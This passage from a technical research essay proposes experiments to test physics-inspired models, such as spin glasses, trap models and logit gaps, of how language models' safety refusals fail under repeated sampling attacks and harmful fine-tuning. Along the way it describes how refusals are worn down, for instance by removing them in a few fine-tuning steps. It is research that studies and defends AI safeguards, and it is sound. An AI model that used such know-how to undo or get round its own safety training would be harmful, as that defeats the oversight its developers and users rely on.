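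The simplest alternative uses one number per prompt, the logit gap between refusing and answering, and could also explain Biroli's temperature results. If the gap follows a bell curve across prompts, with a mean of 4.4 and a spread of 1.8, it nearly reproduces the law Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A low-dimensional mechanism is therefore compatible with barriers that vary by prompt, as long as "barrier" means only this gap. Biroli's probes are also consistent with this explanation.

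In this picture, lowering the gap by 2 multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 7.4 for every prompt, and the most resistant prompts remain the most resistant. In a spin glass, the effect of a field depends on which valleys it favours, so a field could change which prompts are most resistant. The probes of Kirch and colleagues suggest that a single number is not enough, since a probe that predicts success for one attack often fails for another. But a handful of features would be enough to produce that result, far fewer than the enormous number of valleys in a spin glass.

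*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses hierarchical clustering to group the directions for the 11 kinds of refusal. The resulting tree is weak evidence for a hierarchy, because the method produces a tree from any table of similarities, including a random one. The groups also broadly follow the categories that the researchers chose in advance. The clustering compares directions averaged over prompts, whereas replica symmetry breaking concerns separate responses to the same prompt.

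## Measurements that could decide between the accounts

The claim of replica symmetry breaking concerns pairs of responses to the same prompt, so success rates cannot test it. Other disagreements between the accounts also depend on feasible measurements that researchers have only partly made. Six experiments would settle most of these disagreements. The people who proposed the models have stated only some of the rival predictions, and the rest follow from the models.

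### Overlap between responses to one prompt

In the first experiment, a model gives 1,000 responses to each of several hundred harmful prompts. Comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt yields 499,500 similarities, and each prompt's distribution of similarities is analyzed separately.

Spin-glass theory supplies several tests for real text, though Halder and colleagues do not derive one from their tree of basins. According to *The Phase Transitions in a p spin Glass Model* (2026), the overlaps cluster around a single value without replica symmetry breaking and have a more complicated distribution with it. But extra peaks are weak evidence of replica symmetry breaking, because a plain mixture of refusals and answers also produces more than one. The simplest form of replica symmetry breaking, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) describes, produces just two peaks, as would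 any set of equally distant groups.

The variation between prompts is more informative. Let Y be the probability that two responses to a given prompt have an overlap above some chosen value. In Parisi's theory, Y varies from one sample of the disorder to another, and *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* (2024) notes that a single parameter determines its whole distribution. The average of Y therefore fixes its spread:

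variance of Y = average × (1 − average) / 3.

If a fraction q of the responses to a prompt are refusals and the rest are answers, the fraction of response pairs that fall in the same group is Y = q² + (1 − q)². Suppose the logit gap between refusing and answering varies across prompts as a bell curve with a mean of 4.4 and a spread of 1.8, which roughly matches Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Y then has an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10, whereas the spin-glass law requires a standard deviation of 0.14 at that average. About 400 prompts should be enough to tell these apart. In the mixture, Y also never falls below 0.5.

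To estimate Y from n responses that fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, one can use

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

which is correct on average for any n. If 100 responses form groups of 90, 6 and 4, the estimate is 0.81. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses one minus this quantity to measure how often two correct solutions to a problem take different approaches. Some of its evaluations draw only eight responses per prompt. That is enough for an average over many prompts, but the spin-glass law concerns the spread between prompts, and noisy estimates would inflate it.

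The last part of the test checks whether the responses form a hierarchy. If they form a tree, the two smallest pairwise similarities among any three responses are equal. Distances with the corresponding property are called *ultrametric*. A plain mixture of equally distant groups also passes this test, so only groups nested within groups count as evidence of a hierarchy.

Even then, apparent hierarchies are common. *Ontology from Local Hierarchical Structure in Text* found that 86 per cent of triplets of terms from a Wikipedia article on artificial intelligence were ultrametric, but in 36 per cent of the triplets all three distances were equal, so there was no nesting. Random points in a high-dimensional space also tend to be almost equally far apart. Some definitions of distance guarantee a hierarchy. *Kinetic metric for basins of attraction of RNA secondary structures* (2026) points out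 that measuring the distance between two folded shapes of a molecule by the lowest pass between them always gives an ultrametric, whatever the landscape. It therefore builds another distance from transition rates before testing for a hierarchy.

Responses need two further controls. The first is to compare them with synthetic responses drawn from a fitted mixture with the same group sizes. The second is to fix the opening and compare only the text that follows, because texts that share an opening share a branch in any model that generates text in order. The plain mixture account fails if the nesting remains after both controls. The replica symmetry breaking account fails if there is no extra nesting and the spread of Y does not follow the law.

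### Similarity of meaning as a stand-in for overlap

Since comparing texts position by position works badly, researchers would probably use embeddings, which turn texts with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, show that this can mislead. Responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8, a threshold that an earlier study took as a sign of convergence. An overlap of 0.7 measured this way may therefore show only that two responses address the same question.

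The same problem exists in physics. If every spin points up 90 per cent of the time, each has an average value of 0.8, and two independent copies have an average overlap of 0.64 without any glass. *Frustration without Glass* (2026) therefore subtracts the average profile and then looks at the width of what remains. For responses, the equivalent is to subtract the average embedding for each response's prompt. This removes the effect of the shared question but leaves the difference between refusals and answers.

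The number of groups also depends on the method. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, with 750 responses per topic. One clustering method found 22 to 41 groups per topic, a second 6 to 17 and a third 4 to 23. When a language model labelled the metaphors for time, 80.5 per cent of the responses contained a river and the rest formed a long tail. This is the closest published measurement to the proposed test, but it used harmless requests and pooled responses from 15 models, which do not form a single Gibbs distribution.

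Other studies measure the internal states of networks. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) applies overlap distributions to the internal codes of autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports 818,904 measurements of how closely the distances between the hidden states of a prompt's tokens resemble distances on a tree. It cautions that a close resemblance does not prove that the model stores a tree. Nobody seems to have published an overlap distribution for a language model's responses to harmful prompts.

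A negative result would also need careful interpretation, because spin-glass theory describes very large systems. *Smoothed-Cubic Spin-Glass Model of Random Lasers* (2025) reports simulations of up to 96 units whose distributions remained far from the three sharp peaks of the exactly solvable model. A hundred-token refusal is a system of about the same size. The experiment should therefore compare responses of several lengths and check whether the distribution approaches the predicted form as length increases.

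### More prompts, same attack

The dispute over the exponential regime is easier to test. Experimenters can keep the model, attack and judge fixed, increase the number of prompts, and record the number of attempts, N, at which survival begins to decay exponentially. Biroli expects this crossover to keep moving to larger N as prompts are added. If there is a true minimum unsafe rate, as in the theorem of Halder and colleagues, the crossover would eventually stop moving.

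Testing the finite-set explanation requires a much larger set of prompts. Under the log-normal law fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hardest prompt typically has an unsafe rate of about 1 in 5,000 in a set of 100, 1 in 11,000 in a set of 400, and 1 in 57,000 in a set of 10,000. A hundredfold increase in prompts therefore moves the crossover only about twelvefold. If the crossover did not move over such a range, the finite-set explanation would fail.

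Biroli's subsets came from only 400 prompts, attacked with random noise, and no published version of the test seems to use injected texts. Researchers who use them should put the same effort into optimising the text for every prompt. Otherwise, a change in the attack could be mistaken for a change in the population.

Searching for a counterexample takes less work. If the minimum unsafe rate is 0.001, any prompt has at most a 5 per cent chance of producing no unsafe response in 3,000 attempts, so a prompt that produces none is evidence against that minimum. But if all 400 prompts were at the minimum, about 20 would produce none by chance. Experimenters who pick out one of these prompts therefore need to test it on new attempts and exclude those that led them to choose it. The method also rules out only a particular value, because the true minimum could be lower.

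New prompts have to come from the same population as the old ones. With labels from the HarmBench classifier, 5 of Biroli's 400 AdvBench prompts produced no unsafe response in 10,000 attempts on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Of 200 HarmBench prompts, 86 produced none in 1,950 attempts. Adding the second set to the first would move the crossover simply because its prompts are harder.

A judge that wrongly flags refusals creates its own minimum. When Biroli added a constant rate of false flags to the fit for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the best-fitting rate for Granite Guardian was about 0.3 per cent. That rate alone would put the crossover at about 330 attempts, but the measured crossover was at 111. The rate of false flags varied between prompts, and on the 20 hardest, where almost all flags were false, it was about 1.4 per cent of responses. Subtracting the same rate for every prompt would therefore leave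 errors on the hardest prompts, where the minimum is measured, so people have to check those prompts separately.

### What a rare response costs

Measuring the lowest unsafe rates takes many samples. With n independent responses, the relative standard error of an estimated unsafe rate is √((1 − q)/(nq)). For a relative error r, the experiment therefore needs

n = (1 − q) / (q r²).

With q = 0.0001 and r = 0.1, this gives 999,900 responses for one prompt, of which about 100 would be unsafe. 400 prompts would need about 400 million responses. All of Biroli's runs total a little under 60 million.

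For a small open model, generating this much text is feasible. Biroli stopped each response at 96 tokens, and a million responses of that length come to 96 million tokens. A processor that generates 10,000 tokens a second would need just under three hours per prompt, or about 1,070 hours for all 400. Labelling the responses is harder. A judge that falsely flags 1.4 per cent of responses would flag about 14,000 safe ones for each prompt, and people would have to find the 100 unsafe ones among them. They would also have to look for unsafe responses that the judge missed.

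The responses must also be independent, but those drawn from the same variant are correlated because they share its barrier. For a typical prompt in Biroli's data for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the correlation between two such responses is about 0.11, so a million responses spread over 10,000 variants would be equivalent to only about 87,000 independent ones. Feng and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by fitting a distribution to 100 attempts per prompt, but their method assumes the shape of the tail, which this test is supposed to determine.

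### New temperatures and new models

Biroli's temperature formula has passed one test, which used a single model and an automatic judge. A stronger test would fit α and the unsafe rates of new models at T = 1, publish predictions for other temperatures, and then compare those predictions with labels that people have checked.

The main rival attributes the barrier to a logit gap Δ at the opening. This follows from the softmax and is not a prediction of Biroli's. It agrees with the trap formula only when answering openings are rare. In general, if one token decides the opening and a share s of the attempted answers is unsafe,

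p = s / (1 + exp(Δ/T)).

The table compares the two for a variant with s = 0.16 and Δ = 1. The trap formula starts from the same unsafe rate at T = 1 and uses α = −ln s.

| Temperature | Unsafe rate from logit gap (%) | Unsafe rate from trap formula (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

Variants with low barriers are therefore the most useful for this test, although they matter least for long attacks.

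The logit-gap account also makes a prediction that needs no fitting to attack results, because researchers can read Δ from the model and measure s, the fraction of answering openings that end in an unsafe response. The account fails if −ln s does not match the fitted α, or if most unsafe responses begin as refusals. The trap formula fails if α has to change with temperature, or if its errors on checked labels are no smaller than those of pure Arrhenius. Both fail in their simple form if s changes with temperature, which is plausible because the sampling temperature also affects every later token.

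The same test should include Biroli's experiments with adjusted noise, because with Granite Guardian's labels the effect on ln p weakened more slowly as temperature rose than the trap model requires. With the HarmBench classifier's labels, the effect was 0.50 at T = 0.5, 0.45 at T = 1 and 0.58 at T = 1.5, but there were too few unsafe responses to establish a trend.

The need for human labels limits the size of this experiment. For each prompt, estimating an unsafe rate of 5 per cent to within 10 per cent takes 1,900 labelled responses, or 9,500 for five temperatures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 labels in total. A practical design would use people to estimate the judge's errors on a random sample and then correct its labels. This has to be done separately at every temperature, because responses become less coherent as the temperature rises and the judge may make different mistakes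 on them. Human review can also leave cases undecided, as it did for 37 of the 500 responses in Biroli's audit.

### Longer safety training before reversal

The fourth experiment trains copies of a model on safe responses for different lengths of time, then trains each copy on unsafe ones and counts the steps until its safety rate falls to a chosen level. Ageing predicts that longer safety training makes reversal slower. In Bouchaud's trap model, a system that has waited eight times as long takes about eight times as long to leave its trap. Applying this to refusals is an inference, since neither Biroli nor Halder and colleagues model training. Elasticity predicts that longer safety training makes reversal faster, as Ji and colleagues argue. If the gradient only pushes the weights downhill, models that start with the same probabilities of refusing should lose their refusals at about the same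 speed. This third prediction is also an inference, and it assumes the models have similar gradients.

The quick reversals that Huang and colleagues saw after 128 to 1,024 steps of safety training count against an eightfold slowdown. A proper test, however, needs models that are equally safe at the start and differ only in how long they have trained. Training with a KL penalty can produce such models. Once the safety rate and the logit gaps have levelled off, developers can continue training on the same objective and save copies after one, two, four and eight times as many steps. The extra steps resemble the waiting time in an experiment on a glass.

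The reversal should also be gentle, because training only on harmful examples changes the loss drastically and could hide any effect of waiting. Physicists test ageing by switching off a weak magnetic field, and using a small share of harmful examples or a low learning rate would be closer to that experiment. Every copy should begin the reversal with the same learning rate and a reset optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes). Otherwise, these settings could produce a difference between copies that looks like memory.

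Matching the models by safety rate alone is not precise enough. Huang and colleagues matched safety rates to within half a percentage point before relearning, but they estimated each rate from 1,000 responses, which gives it a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The log-odds that a response opens with a refusal would be a more sensitive measure, particularly for models that almost always refuse.

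After matching, slower reversal would refute elasticity, faster reversal would refute ageing, and equal speeds would count against both. Relearning should be measured separately, because Huang and colleagues found that a model can lose its refusals quickly and still keep traces of its safety training.

### A path with no barrier

If safe weights are in a metastable state, the loss must rise above its starting value somewhere on every path from them to unsafe weights. Finding one path on which it never does would refute this. The simpler account, forced drift, predicts that such a path exists. Both predictions are inferences from the meaning of metastability and gradient descent, and neither appears in the studies of safety basins.

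The barrier between two states is the smallest rise above the starting level that any path between them requires. If the loss starts at 1.0 and three paths peak at 1.8, 1.4 and 1.1, the barrier is at most 0.1. The study of RNA defines barriers in the same way, but it works with a finite set of shapes and can list the moves between them. Nobody can check every path through billions of weights, so failing to find a low path would be weak evidence for a barrier, although finding one would rule out a high barrier between those two models for that loss.

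The choice of loss determines what a result means.

| Loss measured on | What a path without a rise would establish |
|---|---|
| Harmful training examples | Harmful fine-tuning need not cross a barrier |
| Safety training examples | Little, since the loss should rise as refusals disappear |
| Ordinary text | The model can keep its language ability on the way |
| The original safety objective | The unsafe model scores at least as well, so the objective did not favour refusing |

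A metastable state also requires that a better state exist. Under the original safety objective, an unsafe model should score worse than a safe one, so the safe model would be more stable. Metastability makes more sense for the loss on harmful examples, where the unsafe weights do score better.

For that loss, the path that takes the least compute to test is the one fine-tuning already follows. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals in six gradient steps on 100 examples. Measuring the loss at the starting weights, after each step, and at ten points between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints would require only 67 evaluations. Each evaluation should use all 100 examples, because the loss on a single training batch can rise or fall with the choice of examples. If the full loss rises somewhere along the path, the next step is to add a bend and train its position to lower the loss, as studies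 of mode connectivity do. The search should allow all the weights to change, since a path restricted to LoRA updates might meet a rise that other paths avoid.

No one seems to have published a search for a low-loss path between a refusing model and its harmfully fine-tuned version. The closest work measured either safety along a direction of harmful fine-tuning or barriers between copies of a model trained on different tasks.

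### Recovery at a chosen depth

The last experiment would connect the prompt-level models to shallow safety alignment. Experimenters would train separate copies of one chat model to recover after harmful openings of 5, 20 or 100 tokens. A control copy would get the same number of additional examples, all ordinary refusals. For each copy, the experimenters would measure the per-token KL divergence from the base model and fit α and β to attacks with random noise.

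Neither the trap model nor the spin glass predicts the outcome, because neither has a variable for token position. The logit-gap account does predict one, although this prediction is also an inference. Recovery training should mainly reduce s, the share of attempted answers that end up unsafe, and so raise α. Additional refusals should mainly widen the gap at the opening, and so raise the barriers (lower β).

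For example, reducing s from 16 to 4 per cent raises α by 1.39, from 1.83 to 3.22, and divides the unsafe rate by 4 at every temperature. When answering openings are rare, widening the gap by the same amount divides the unsafe rate by 16 at T = 0.5, by 4 at T = 1 and by 2.5 at T = 1.5. Sampling at three temperatures would therefore distinguish the two kinds of training even if they gave equal protection at T = 1.

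If recovery training changes the late KL divergence and reduces s but leaves α unchanged, the proposed link between α and recovery is wrong. If both kinds of training change α and β in the same proportions, α and β do not distinguish an opening from what follows it. A landscape theory could also pass this test, but it would first need a rule for how barriers depend on token position and training.

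Two details of Biroli's method would need to change. Choosing a separate noise strength for each model would hide part of the effect of training, so every copy should receive the same noise. The limit of 96 tokens per response is also too low to capture a response that turns harmful and then recovers after 100 tokens.

The KL measurement has its own confound, because an answer supplied by another model may open with text that the chat model almost never writes. Training could then greatly change the late KL divergence without affecting ordinary attacks. Experimenters should measure the divergence both on supplied harmful answers and on harmful openings that the model wrote itself.

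Qi and colleagues measured KL profiles and attack success after recovery training, and Biroli fitted barriers before and after a developer's full chat training, but nobody seems to have combined the two. Each of Biroli's smaller runs used 128,000 responses, from 100 prompts with 40 variants each and 32 responses per variant. Repeating this for the original model and four copies, at three temperatures each, would take 1.92 million responses. That is about twice as many as are needed to measure a single unsafe rate of 0.0001, and the longer responses would take more compute.
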